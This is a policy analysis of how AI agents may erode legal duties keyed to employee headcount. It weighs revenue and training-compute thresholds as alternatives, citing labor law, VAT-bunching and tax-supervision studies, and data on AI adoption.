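- **A single employer.** The US family leave regulations treat separate companies as one if they are integrated enough. The test considers common management, connected operations, central control of labor relations, and common ownership. French courts developed a similar idea, the "economic and social unit", under which legally separate companies must set up a joint staff committee.
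- **Joint employers.** Under the family leave regulations, an agency worker usually has two employers, the agency and its client, and both must count the worker. French labor law counts agency workers toward the staff committee threshold in proportion to the time they spent at the firm over the past 12 months. It also counts a contractor's employees who have worked on the firm's premises for at least a year. In both cases, it leaves out people who are replacing an absent employee.

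The US joint-employer rule also normally requires the agency to grant the leave and give the worker the job back afterward. The client's own staff can benefit too, because counting the agency workers can bring the client up to the 50-employee threshold.

None of these tests counts work that no person does. Suppose a firm with 40 employees at one site needs the output of 15 more workers:

| Where the extra output comes from | Headcount for US family leave |
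|---|---|
| 15 agency workers at the site | 55 |
| 15 employees of a nearby company that the owner runs as part of the same business | 55 |
| Machines | 40 |
| AI agents | 40 |

Under the joint-employer test, some of the agent supplier's staff could still count toward the customer's headcount. If the supplier assigns 12 staff to check the agents' work and the customer directs them day to day, the customer may be their joint employer. Its headcount could then rise from 40 to 52. It would stay at 40 if the customer bought a finished service and never directed the supplier's staff.

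Adding up employees across companies with the same owner also achieves less when each company has few employees. If an owner runs ten companies, each with four employees and hundreds of agents, the combined total is only 40 employees, so the business is still below a threshold of 50 even when the test works as intended.

### Where the precedent fails

When a law ignores contract workers, legislators can protect both those workers and the firm's other staff by counting the contract workers and giving them the same rights. Counting AI agents could protect only the human staff. If the firm with 40 employees had to count 15 agents, its employees would gain family leave, which is irrelevant to agents. The agents would serve only as a measure of the firm's size, and legislators would have to show that counting them measures size better than revenue or another figure does.

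Contract workers can also help to enforce the law. They know where they work and for how long, and they can complain, join a union or sue. In the Steel Authority case, a union argued for the contract workers. An AI agent has no interest in whether the firm counts it correctly, so a regulator would depend on the firm's records, the AI supplier or an employee who reports the firm.

The number of agents is also much less stable than the number of agency workers. A firm could run 500 agents for one hour each night and none during the day. An inspector would find 500 or zero depending on the time of the visit. A count weighted by time, like the one France uses for agency workers, would give about 21. Even that figure depends on how the law defines an agent, since a single program may handle many tasks at once.

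In India, the work that moved outside the dismissal rule still gave people jobs, and many of them later became permanent employees. Work that moves to AI agents gives people neither a job nor a route back into protected employment. Large Indian plants took about 15 years to raise the share of contract workers from 21% to 40%, because staffing companies had to find and place each worker. A firm can rent another hundred agents in minutes if its systems are ready for them. India's national code came into force 24 years after the Supreme Court's ruling, and a similar delay with AI agents could leave many more people without protection before the law changed.

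## Checking whether AI is already lowering headcounts

Lawmakers could respond faster than India's did if they could see firms leaving a duty as it happened. For a threshold of 50 employees, three changes in the data would suggest that AI is eroding coverage:

- Revenue per employee rises among firms with fewer than 50 employees, and rises faster in industries where AI can do much of the work.
- The cluster of firms just below 50 grows in those industries but not in others.
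- Firms that had more than 50 employees drop below that number and stay there, while their output holds up.

No published study appears to have tested for any of these changes by December 2026. According to MIT Sloan, Van Reenen, an economist who helped produce the French estimates, has said that a firm could avoid extra regulation by adopting digital technology instead of hiring, and that some firms near 50 employees do make changes of this kind. But that research used data from before generative AI.

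The closest thing to a test of revenue per employee comes from the payroll company Gusto, which followed 7,700 small businesses for almost three years. When the share of a business's work that AI tools could help with rose by 10 percentage points, its monthly revenue was 2.2% higher six months later and its headcount 1.6% higher, according to Accounting Today's *AI connected to slightly more hiring, but growth favors older workers*. These figures imply about 0.6% more revenue per employee. But Gusto measured the kind of work people did, not whether they used AI, and it did not look at employee-count thresholds.

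### A test with payroll and tax records

A statistical agency could check for all three changes by linking records that governments usually hold already. Payroll or social security records show how many people a firm really employs, which matters because French firms often declared the wrong number. Tax records show revenue. The agency could proceed in four steps:

1. Rate each industry's exposure to AI by the jobs its firms had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, since later job lists already reflect AI's effects.
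2. Treat companies with the same owner as one firm, and include firms that opened or closed during the period.
3. Take the measurements every year from about 2015, to show what was normal before generative AI.
4. Subtract the change in less exposed industries from the change in exposed ones, to remove the effects of recessions and other shocks that hit both.

| Change | What to measure | Other possible cause | Check |
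|---|---|---|---|
| Higher revenue per employee | Revenue per worker, after inflation, in firms with 30–49 workers | Firms moved work to contractors | Deduct payments to contractors |
| More bunching | Firms with 45–49 workers, compared with the number expected | The duties became more expensive | Look for the same change in less exposed industries |
| Lasting drops | Firms that fall from 50–99 workers to below 50 for at least two years with steady revenue | Ordinary turnover, or the sale of a division | Compare with the rate before 2022 |

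Suppose that before 2022, 4% of firms with 50–99 workers in every industry had a lasting drop in headcount. The rate then rises to 7% in industries exposed to AI and to 5% in the others. The estimated effect of AI is the three-point rise in exposed industries minus the one-point rise in the others, or 2% of firms in exposed industries.

Firms can make lasting cuts in headcount to save money as well as to avoid legal requirements, so the agency should also record whether they stop at 48 or 49 employees or end up well below that.

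None of the three measures would detect a new firm that never reaches 50 employees. The agency should therefore also track the share of each industry's workers and revenue in firms above the threshold.

The test needs records on nearly all firms, because a modest fall in headcounts pushes few firms below a threshold. If AI reduced every firm's staff by 6%, only firms that would have had 50 to 53 employees would drop below 50. In the French size distribution, those firms make up about 6% of firms with 50 or more employees.

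Data on which firms use AI would improve the test further. *Who Adopts AI* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked two Danish surveys on firms' use of AI to government registers of employers and employees, so the method is feasible. But simply comparing users with non-users would mislead, because successful firms adopt AI more often. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that, among US public companies, those in the top quarter by revenue are 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise.

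The US is less prepared than Denmark. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that the government, researchers and the public all lack detailed, timely data on how AI affects firms and workers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and two bills in Congress would bring the work of measuring these effects together in an AI Workforce Research Hub, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

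### New firms

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence is indirect. The clearest sign of smaller firms comes from start-ups. Bowen (2026), in *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, used Gusto's payroll records to compare businesses founded in 2023 and 2024. Among information businesses (such as software and media companies) and professional services (such as law and accounting firms), the 2024 group had about 6% fewer employees after 12 months than the 2023 group. The gap was about 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 10% in other large technology hubs. He found no meaningful change outside the hubs and no significant difference in other industries.

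This pattern fits AI, since the change appears where people probably adopted it first. But Bowen compared firms from different years rather than AI users with non-users, and his data covered only Gusto customers. He calls the 6% estimate conservative because falling interest rates should have helped the newer firms hire. He also says, however, that rates began to fall only in late 2024, so many of those firms spent most of their first year without that help.

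The 6% could also come from a change in who starts a business. If AI makes it easier to start a company, more people will open very small ones, and the average will fall even if no founder hires fewer people than before. US business applications rose to about 500,000 a month by late 2025.

In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024. They compared areas of about five square kilometers within the same city, some with AI patents from 2010 to 2019 and some without. After ChatGPT's release, the areas with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Across China, that amounts to about 51,000 extra firms per quarter, or 6% of all new firms.

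Small firms account for the entire increase in new firms, while the number of new large firms declined. Founding teams also shrank, and people who had started companies before now started smaller ones, which a change in who becomes a founder can't explain. The main weakness of this evidence for employee thresholds is that Cai and colleagues define a small firm as one with registered capital below 1 million yuan, so a firm they count as small can still hire 60 people later.

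#### Famous examples

The best-known cases are far more extreme than these averages. *The Headless Firm* cites an estimate that the image-generation company Midjourney earns $200 million a year with fewer than 40 employees, or more than $5 million per employee. US federal family leave rules don't apply to a company that small, regardless of its earnings.

Such cases are weak evidence about typical firms, because people notice them for being unusual. The thousands of AI start-ups that have few employees because they have few customers get little attention. Midjourney also may not have replaced any staff with agents, since it can supply its AI product to another million users without hiring in proportion. Software companies could grow this way before generative AI. WhatsApp had 450 million users and 55 engineers when Facebook bought it in 2014.

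Although the average firm hasn't changed, one exceptional firm can still matter for a duty that protects customers, because it may serve millions of people.

### Existing firms that adopt AI

Small firms that adopt AI seem to hire more. The 7% increase in headcount that Gusto reported in September 2026 comes from comparing 1,593 businesses that used generative AI with 669 that knew about it but didn't use it. The two groups' headcounts moved in parallel before adoption, and afterward the gap grew from about 4.5% to 6.8% over four quarters. Many of the new employees were therapists, teachers, cooks and others who worked directly with customers, which suggests that AI saved time on paperwork and let owners expand their main business.

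Almost all of this growth happened below the thresholds that matter most. Businesses with fewer than ten employees grew by about 10% relative to similar non-users, or by less than one person each. Gusto measured no change among businesses with 10 to 24 employees, the group that includes the US thresholds of 15 and 20. Its results don't isolate firms with about 50 employees. The businesses chose whether to adopt AI, and owners who were planning to expand may have been more likely to try it.

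Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, measured AI use by what firms paid for it. They matched records from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, with online professional profiles of the staff at 21,559 US firms. They then compared firms that had started paying for AI with firms that would start later:

| AI spending | Firms | Average staff before adoption | Monthly AI spending per employee | Change in headcount over two years |
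|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,664 | 27 | $33.67 | 10.2% more |
| Low | 3,969 | 193 | $2.78 | No significant change |

The increase among high spenders may not be entirely due to AI. These firms were already growing quickly, and their headcounts differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 earlier months the researchers checked. A start-up that has just raised money might buy AI tools and hire people at the same time.

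Even the high spenders paid only about $900 a month for a firm of average size over the first three months. The result therefore mostly describes firms that gave their staff AI tools and may not apply to firms that hand whole jobs to agents.

AI may also replace people who never counted toward a threshold. Kharazian and colleagues describe earlier research by Stevens, which found that firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers cut that spending after ChatGPT's release and adopted AI more intensively, adding about three cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut. Employee headcounts could stay level while this happens and fall only once there are few freelancers left to replace.

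Large companies show little change so far. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) rated how deeply 510 large US companies used AI from 2016 to 2025, based on their annual reports to regulators. By 2025, 11% had built AI deeply into their business. It found no large-scale fall in headcounts and no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee. The data end before the first quarter of 2026, when Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs and Amazon cut 16,000.

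These companies are also a poor place to look for lost coverage. Half of the yearly headcounts in the data are above 20,000, so a typical company could halve its staff and still be well above every threshold discussed here.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 117,000 responses from November 2025 to early 2026 to a US Census Bureau survey of firms of all sizes. The response rate was around 10%. About 18% of firms used AI, and two-thirds of these used it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. Only 2% of firms made AI-related staff cuts, but cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in it. If that link holds, cuts will become more common as use deepens.

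### Fewer jobs for young workers

The strongest evidence that AI reduces hiring is about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

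Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, not dismissals or resignations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. The sample also leans toward larger firms and includes only those that stayed in the data throughout. The data can show that firms hire fewer juniors, but not how many firms have dropped below 50 employees.

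Managers expect more of the same. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors*, surveyed 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. The median firm had 38 employees, so many were close to thresholds of the kind discussed here. When asked how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years, most managers expected no effect, but those who expected a change mostly expected to hire less:

| Type of employee | Less hiring | No effect | More hiring |
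|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | 31.3% | 63% | 5.5% |
| Experienced | 24.9% | 65% | 10.1% |

The expected changes may be small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, in which executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years and raise output by 0.8%. In a firm of 50, a 0.7% cut is about a third of one job.

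### Why the findings can all be true

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Those that find more hiring compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, and the gap between the two groups can grow because the non-adopters lose business. Suppose two competing firms have 50 employees each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 52, while its rival shrinks to 49. The adopter now has 6% more staff than its rival, and total employment has risen from 100 to 101. But the 49 people at the rival have lost every protection that starts at 50 employees, so coverage can fall even when adopters hire more.

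The Ramp and ADP data also cover different firms, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Entry-level employment rose by 12% among the high spenders in the Ramp data, but these were mostly small, fast-growing firms. The ADP sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, and it tracks employment by occupation rather than by whether a firm has adopted AI. Expanding small firms may be hiring juniors while larger employers stop replacing theirs.

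Evidence through mid-2026 suggests that firms that already existed when they adopted AI have had stable or slightly higher headcounts. A reviewer has more reason to expect lost coverage among new firms, which seem to start smaller. That loss would take years to appear in data on a threshold of 50, because most start-ups are far below that size after 12 months. A 6% gap in a firm of five is less than a third of a job, and nobody yet knows whether the gap will widen or close as these firms grow.

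### What disclosure laws have recorded

Some states now ask employers directly whether AI caused a layoff. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, describes three such laws, all of which build on the rules for layoff notices:

| State | In effect | What the state requires | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2025 | Employers state on the notice whether the layoffs are related to AI | No notice cited AI in the first year |
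| Connecticut (Public Act 26-15) | October 2026 | Notices address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change | In effect for about two months |
| California (SB 951) | July 2027 | Employers give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations | Not yet in effect |

New York's count of zero is hard to reconcile with what companies say elsewhere. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts across the US, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026, or 21% of all cuts. The figure for the same period in 2025 was 54,694.

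The two counts measure different things, because New York's covers only layoffs in one state that are large enough to require a notice. Companies also have a reason to cite AI in public announcements, where it can make a layoff look like modernization instead of a sign of weak sales, but citing it on a government form could invite questions from regulators and unions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." New York's figure is therefore very weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs, and Challenger's total probably includes some cuts that companies would have made anyway.

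California's law may produce better data, because it requires the state's Employment Development Department to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology and to study AI's effect on hiring. Giella also describes the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor.

Layoff reports alone would still miss most of the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because a firm can stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off. They also don't show whether a firm has dropped below a threshold. California could fill both gaps using the payroll tax filings that the department already collects. The department's quarterly summary could include how many firms moved above or below 50 and 100 employees, and how many people worked for them.

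## Keying duties to revenue

A duty keyed to revenue doesn't lapse when a firm replaces staff with AI agents, as long as the firm keeps selling as much. For example, the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires commercial organizations that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep forced labor out of their operations and supply chains. Regulations set the £36 million threshold in 2015, and it counts worldwide sales, including those of subsidiaries. A clothing retailer with £40 million in sales must publish the statement whether it has 300 employees or 12.

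Some revenue-only duties apply to far smaller or far larger firms. UK businesses must register for value-added tax (VAT) once their taxable turnover over 12 months passes £90,000. The government kept that threshold from April 2026, according to Autus' *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025). Most large economies require multinational groups with revenue of about €750 million or more to report their profits and the tax they pay in each country to tax authorities. The EU's turnover tests for non-EU companies also don't use headcount.

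### What revenue measures well and badly

Revenue is a reasonable measure of a firm's reach in a market, because it depends on how many customers the firm has and how much they buy. It also gives some indication of the firm's ability to pay for compliance, since those costs come out of revenue.

AI can make services cheaper, so a firm's revenue may fall even if it serves as many people as before. Suppose a tax-advice firm charges 100,000 clients £400 each and earns £40 million. AI agents take over the advising, and competition pushes the price down to £80. The firm now earns £8 million from the same 100,000 clients, far below a threshold of £36 million, although a mistake in its advice could harm just as many people. A drafter who replaces an employee threshold with a revenue threshold should therefore consider whether prices in the industry are likely to fall.

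Revenue is also a poor guide for three kinds of organization:

- **Low-margin traders** look better able to pay than they are, like the commodity trader that keeps only 1% of its sales.
- **Firms that do harm before they earn** look harmless. A start-up can collect health data from five million users of a free app for years before it charges anyone.
- **Public bodies** have budgets and few sales. A city council that lets AI agents decide housing claims could affect thousands of people without reaching any revenue threshold. Its yearly spending would be a better measure.

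Inflation pushes coverage in the other direction. Spain has a special tax unit for firms with more than €6 million in revenue, and the threshold did not change between 1995 and 2007. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) reports that the number of firms in the unit rose from 11,107 to 34,923 over that period, mainly because of nominal growth. The unit's staff barely grew. The UK raised its VAT threshold from £85,000 to £90,000 in April 2024, after seven years without a change. ICAEW's *VAT registration threshold to increase* (2024) reports that the tax authority, HMRC, expected more than 28,000 businesses to leave the system as a result.

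### Small firms below the UK VAT threshold

Registering for VAT can be expensive for a business that sells to consumers. A hairdresser with sales just over £90,000 who can't raise her prices has to pay about £15,000 in VAT, minus what she can reclaim on her purchases. Business customers can usually reclaim the VAT they pay, so a supplier can add it to the price without losing them.

Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, used tax records on almost a million UK companies from 2004 to 2015. They fitted a curve to estimate how many companies to expect in each £1,000 band of turnover, as Moreau did for French headcounts. The number of extra companies just below the threshold was about 1.4 times the number expected in a single band. Among companies with little reason to register voluntarily, this ratio ranged from 0.5 in the industries that sell least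 to consumers to about 1.4 in those that sell most to them. About 43% of companies below the threshold had registered anyway, often because they could then reclaim VAT on their purchases.

Construction businesses, for example, bunch just below the VAT threshold. In 2019/20, when the threshold was £85,000, 4,445 of them had a turnover up to £1,000 below it and 1,425 had a turnover up to £1,000 above it, according to HMRC data published in *The VAT cliff edge*.

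#### Did these firms sell less or report less?

This can't be answered from a cluster in reported turnover, as the French headcounts showed. *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024) looked at turnover growth. The threshold rose from £58,000 to £81,000 over the period studied, so firms with the same turnover were close to it in some years and far from it in others. Growth began to slow when turnover was about £22,000 below the threshold. Average growth was 7% a year, and near the threshold it was up to two or three percentage points lower.

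Growth in the firms' costs slowed in a similar way, which suggests that they really were doing less business, since a firm hiding only its sales would still report its full costs. But firms could hide costs too, so the cost figures don't rule out under-reporting, and Liu and colleagues found some signs of it in their earlier study.

Firms that register for VAT voluntarily gain nothing by staying below the threshold, so they provide a check on the growth research. *Is the VAT threshold in the UK too high?*, an earlier summary of that research from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, reports that their growth did not slow, while growth among other firms fell by three to four percentage points.

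Businesses also described their methods in a survey for HMRC that Liu and colleagues cite. Of the unregistered businesses near the threshold, 20% admitted doing something to stay below it. The most common methods among them were:

| Method | Share of those who restricted turnover | Less work done? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the business or stopping advertising | 47% | Yes |
| Turning down work | 21% | Yes |
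| Asking customers to buy the materials | 16% | No |
| Cutting prices | 10% | No |
| Splitting the business | 10% | No |

Most of the businesses that stayed below the threshold seem to have done so by actually limiting their sales, but a sizable minority kept working and changed what counted as their turnover. The total lost turnover is small for an economy the size of the UK's. The government's budget forecaster put it at £350 million in 2023, according to the Tax Foundation, a US think tank.

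A reform in Pakistan also points to a mixture of real growth and fuller reporting. The government raised its VAT threshold from 5 million to 10 million rupees, and Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth*, estimate that firms held back by the old threshold then reported about 38% more revenue and 21% more costs. The higher costs suggest real growth, but revenue rose much more than costs, so some of the added sales may previously have gone unreported.

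### Spanish firms avoiding closer supervision

In Spain, a special unit checks the taxes of firms with more than €6 million in revenue. The unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified on average, but tax rates and reporting requirements don't change at the threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez studied company accounts covering about 80% of Spanish firms with €3 million to €9 million in revenue from 1995 to 2007, and found clear bunching below the threshold. Firms that responded to the threshold reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less revenue than they otherwise would have, or 4.6% to 8.7% of the total.

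The same firms did not bunch below another revenue threshold, even though staying under it would have lowered their corporate tax rate by five percentage points. They apparently cared more about avoiding auditors than about paying less tax.

To find out whether firms sold less or hid sales, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez compared costs with revenue on either side of the threshold. A firm that really holds back its output is unusually productive for its size, so it needs little material and labor for each euro of sales. If many such firms sit just below €6 million, both cost ratios should jump up above it. A firm that hides sales has the full costs and only part of the revenue, so both ratios should fall. A firm may also invent purchases to lower its taxable profit and pay some wages off the books to save payroll tax. In that case, the two ratios should move in opposite directions:

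| What firms below €6 million do | Materials as a share of revenue, above the threshold | Wages as a share of revenue, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sell less | Higher | Higher |
| Hide sales | Lower | Lower |
| Hide sales and misstate costs | Lower | Higher |
| Spanish data | Lower (from almost 80% to 78%) | Higher (from 10% to 11%) |

The data fit the third explanation. Some firms may have held back real output, but the test shows that this can't fully explain the data. Reported taxable profit also rises from 5% of revenue below the threshold to 6% above it, and the gap persists among firms with revenue far from €6 million. Misreporting therefore seems common among smaller firms in general.

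#### Where third-party records help

Spanish firms must tell the tax authority how much they sold to and bought from each trading partner. If a metalworking firm leaves out a €100,000 sale, its customer will probably still report the purchase, because it lowers the customer's own taxes. A computer can flag the mismatch for an auditor to follow up. A restaurant's missing sales are harder to catch this way, because its guests have no tax reason to keep their receipts.

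More auditors are therefore a greater threat to firms that sell to other businesses, and these firms bunched more. The average reduction in reported revenue was €110,000 to €150,000 in industries such as transport and metal manufacturing, and €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels. In the UK, firms that sell to consumers bunched more, because the threshold there triggers a tax that consumers can't reclaim. Using these studies to predict responses to a new rule requires knowing what begins at the threshold and which firms it would burden.

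### What changes at €750 million

The British and Spanish results cover firms with less than €9 million in revenue, so they may not predict how groups would respond to a threshold of €750 million. Groups of that size have outside auditors, and shareholders and lenders who like to see high sales, which makes hiding revenue riskier. But they also have more subsidiaries they can move revenue between.

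A firm gains from turning away sales to stay below a revenue threshold only if the lost profit is smaller than the cost of the duty, which limits how much business it would actually give up. If a reporting duty costs €500,000 a year and each extra euro of sales brings ten cents of profit, a firm would turn away at most €5 million of business, or 0.7% of the threshold. VAT causes a much stronger reaction because it takes a share of all the firm's sales.

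AI agents lower the limit further. Serving one more customer costs an AI-run firm very little, so it may make fifty cents of profit on each extra euro of revenue. It would then turn away at most €1 million of revenue to avoid the same duty. Such firms should be less likely than others to refuse work and more likely to change what counts as their revenue.

### How an AI-run firm could report less revenue

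A firm can stay below a revenue threshold by splitting into several companies. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez mention that the Spanish tax agency has documented firms moving part of their revenue into new companies. A split normally means duplicating managers and office staff, but an owner can copy a set of AI agents cheaply. Adding up the revenue of commonly owned companies is an effective remedy, and it works better than adding up their headcount, because ten companies with four employees each have only 40 employees in total but can have £50 million in revenue. The rule has to cover every form of common ownership. The Modern Slavery Act counts a company's subsidiaries but not its sister companies, so a person who directly owns two companies with £20 million in revenue each could keep both below the £36 million threshold.

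**Moving sales to affiliates abroad.** A firm whose agents work online can have a foreign affiliate sign its customer contracts. A test that counts only the domestic company's sales then leaves those sales out, but a test that counts the whole group's sales, or sales by where the customer is, still includes them.

A firm close to the revenue threshold in December can try to stay under it by billing some customers in January. Under normal accounting rules, revenue counts when the firm delivers the service, so the firm would also have to delay the work or misstate the delivery date. This is hard to repeat, because moving £1 million into January adds £1 million to the next year's total. Averaging revenue over two or three years removes most of the benefit.

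**Reporting only commission.** This may be the most tempting option for AI-run firms, many of which could act as go-betweens. Suppose an online travel company uses agents to sell £100 million of hotel stays a year and passes £80 million on to the hotels. If it buys the rooms and resells them, its turnover is £100 million. If it rewrites its contracts so that the hotels sell directly to the guests, its turnover is only its commission:

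| | Company resells rooms | Company arranges sales for hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Guests pay | £100 million | £100 million |
| Hotels receive | £80 million | £80 million |
| Company's turnover | £100 million | £20 million |
| Modern slavery statement | Required | Not required |

The guests, the hotels and the company's profit are the same as before. Accounting rules limit the maneuver by making it depend on who controls the service before the customer gets it, but a company can change its contracts to transfer that control.

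UK taxi apps show how firms move from one such arrangement to the next. Until January 2026, apps such as Uber could pay VAT on their margin instead of the full fare, and traditional taxi firms had called for an end to this, according to Crowe's *Autumn Budget* (2025). The government then ended this option for operators that work in London or sell rides in their own name elsewhere. According to Osborne Clarke's *The UK Budget*, operators outside London are likely to keep or adopt an agency model, in which they only arrange rides, to minimize VAT on fares. Operators in London can't act as agents, so VAT at 20% generally applies to the full fare. A law meant to measure a firm's reach could avoid this problem by counting the total value of the sales the firm arranges.

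The builders who asked customers to buy their own materials used a simpler version of the same idea. An AI-run firm could ask its customers to pay the cloud provider directly for the computing its agents use. If computing makes up £10 million of the firm's £40 million in sales, this would cut its turnover to £30 million.

### Is revenue easier to hide than workers?

Garicano and colleagues (2016) assert that hiding taxable revenue is "much easier" than hiding workers, but they do not test the claim. It is plausible for income that nobody else reports. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) note that people in Italy and Denmark quite possibly leave more than 40% of such income undeclared.

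The claim is weaker for sales to other businesses, because the customer has its own record and a reason to report it. French employers declared false headcounts even though the social security system had a record of every worker, because nobody compared the two numbers. Whether a firm can hide a figure seems to depend less on what the figure measures than on whether an outsider records it and an official checks that record.

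AI-run firms probably receive most of their money through cards, bank transfers and app stores, all of which leave records. According to Crowe, the UK plans to require VAT invoices in a specified electronic format. This should make the invoices easier to compare. Sales to consumers abroad are still harder to check, since the records may be in a country that doesn't share them.

Having few workers could make hiding revenue easier, because fewer people know the true figures and could report the firm. Economists have argued that the risk of being reported helps keep large firms honest. The Spanish data give this idea little support. Across 16 industries, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no significant link between the typical number of employees and the amount of bunching, though a comparison of industries can't show what would happen in a firm with almost no staff.

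Whether headcount or revenue is easier to hide matters little once a firm has few workers. A firm with 12 employees and £40 million in sales has no reason to hide staff to stay under a 50-employee threshold. An inspector could quickly count its employees but would learn almost nothing about the firm's size. Its sales would be harder to verify, but they would give the regulator a useful indication of how large the firm is.

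### The case for revenue thresholds in AI law

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wants AI laws to use revenue to decide which developers must comply. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, published on the firm's website, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that legislators usually want to spare start-ups, but that thresholds based on training cost or computing power often fail to do so. A small team may have to spend over $100 million on research and training to compete, and under such a threshold it would face the same duties as a technology giant.

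They add that training costs are hard to assign to one firm. If one developer spends $40 million on a base model and another spends $10 million refining it, a regulator could put the second developer's cost at $10 million or $50 million. They estimate that the final training run for one small model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from existing models, cost less than $1,000. Including all the research behind those existing models would bring the figure closer to $1 billion.

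Revenue avoids this problem because it belongs to one company and already appears in its accounts. It also comes later, since a developer earns a lot only after releasing a product that many people pay for. By then, they argue, it can afford lawyers and auditors. They concede that a low threshold would still catch start-ups whose costs exceed their sales, and they criticize a Colorado proposal that set the threshold at $5 million.

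Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this argument, because it invests in start-ups that a revenue threshold would exempt. The interest is clearest where Appenzeller and Perault discuss threshold levels. They write that a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold would probably still separate start-ups from larger companies. It would, but it would also exempt many companies that are not small.

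Their point about ability to pay also has a gap, because low revenue doesn't always mean a small budget. A bakery with low revenue probably has little to spend, but a start-up that can raise $1 billion from investors to train a model can use some of that money to test it for safety, even if it has no sales.

A more serious objection is that a developer with little revenue can release a dangerous model. Suppose a start-up with no sales trains a model that can break into hospital computer systems, and publishes it for anyone to download. Under a threshold of $500 million in revenue, the start-up would not have to test the model for safety before releasing it. It might never have to, because free downloads bring in no money. If its revenue did pass the threshold later, the test would come too late, because the company couldn't take back the copies people had already downloaded.

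Appenzeller and Perault would reply that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. That works well when the user is a bank that rejects loan applicants unfairly, because a regulator can find the bank and fine it, but badly when the user is an anonymous criminal in another country and the developer was the last party who could have prevented the attack.

Revenue is a sensible basis for duties whose cost or importance grows with a developer's business, such as yearly audits or a system for handling customer complaints, but a poor one for duties that developers must meet before a release. This is one reason to use training compute, either alone or together with revenue, as some US state laws do.

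## Keying duties to computing power

A threshold on training compute applies to firms that build AI models, and most firms that replace staff with AI agents do not build any. A lender that rents agents to decide two million loan applications a year uses no training compute, whether it has 20 employees or 2,000. If the lender escapes a duty by cutting its staff below an employee-count threshold, no training-compute threshold can make the duty apply to it again.

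Training compute suits the narrower group of duties that a developer should meet because of what its model could do. Headcount is a poor test for these duties because a small team with enough chips can train a powerful model. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes a similar boundary. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, aim to prevent mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Rules on discrimination, surveillance and data misuse apply to how people use a system, so they need a different measure of size.

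### How to count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, reaching 10^26 operations in a year would take about 10,000 of these chips, and reaching 10^25 would take about 1,000. Real training runs use only part of a chip's maximum speed.

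Engineers can also estimate the total from the design of the model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it is trained on. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Unlike revenue, this number can be calculated by the developer before training starts and checked by a cloud company that rents out the chips, even if that company can't see the model.

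Deciding which training to count is harder. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text (pre-training), then refine it with smaller amounts of data or by trial and error (post-training). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually took about 1% as much computing. The preamble to the EU's AI Act instead counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The EU's approach suits current practice better, because developers now put far more computing into post-training. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler noted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

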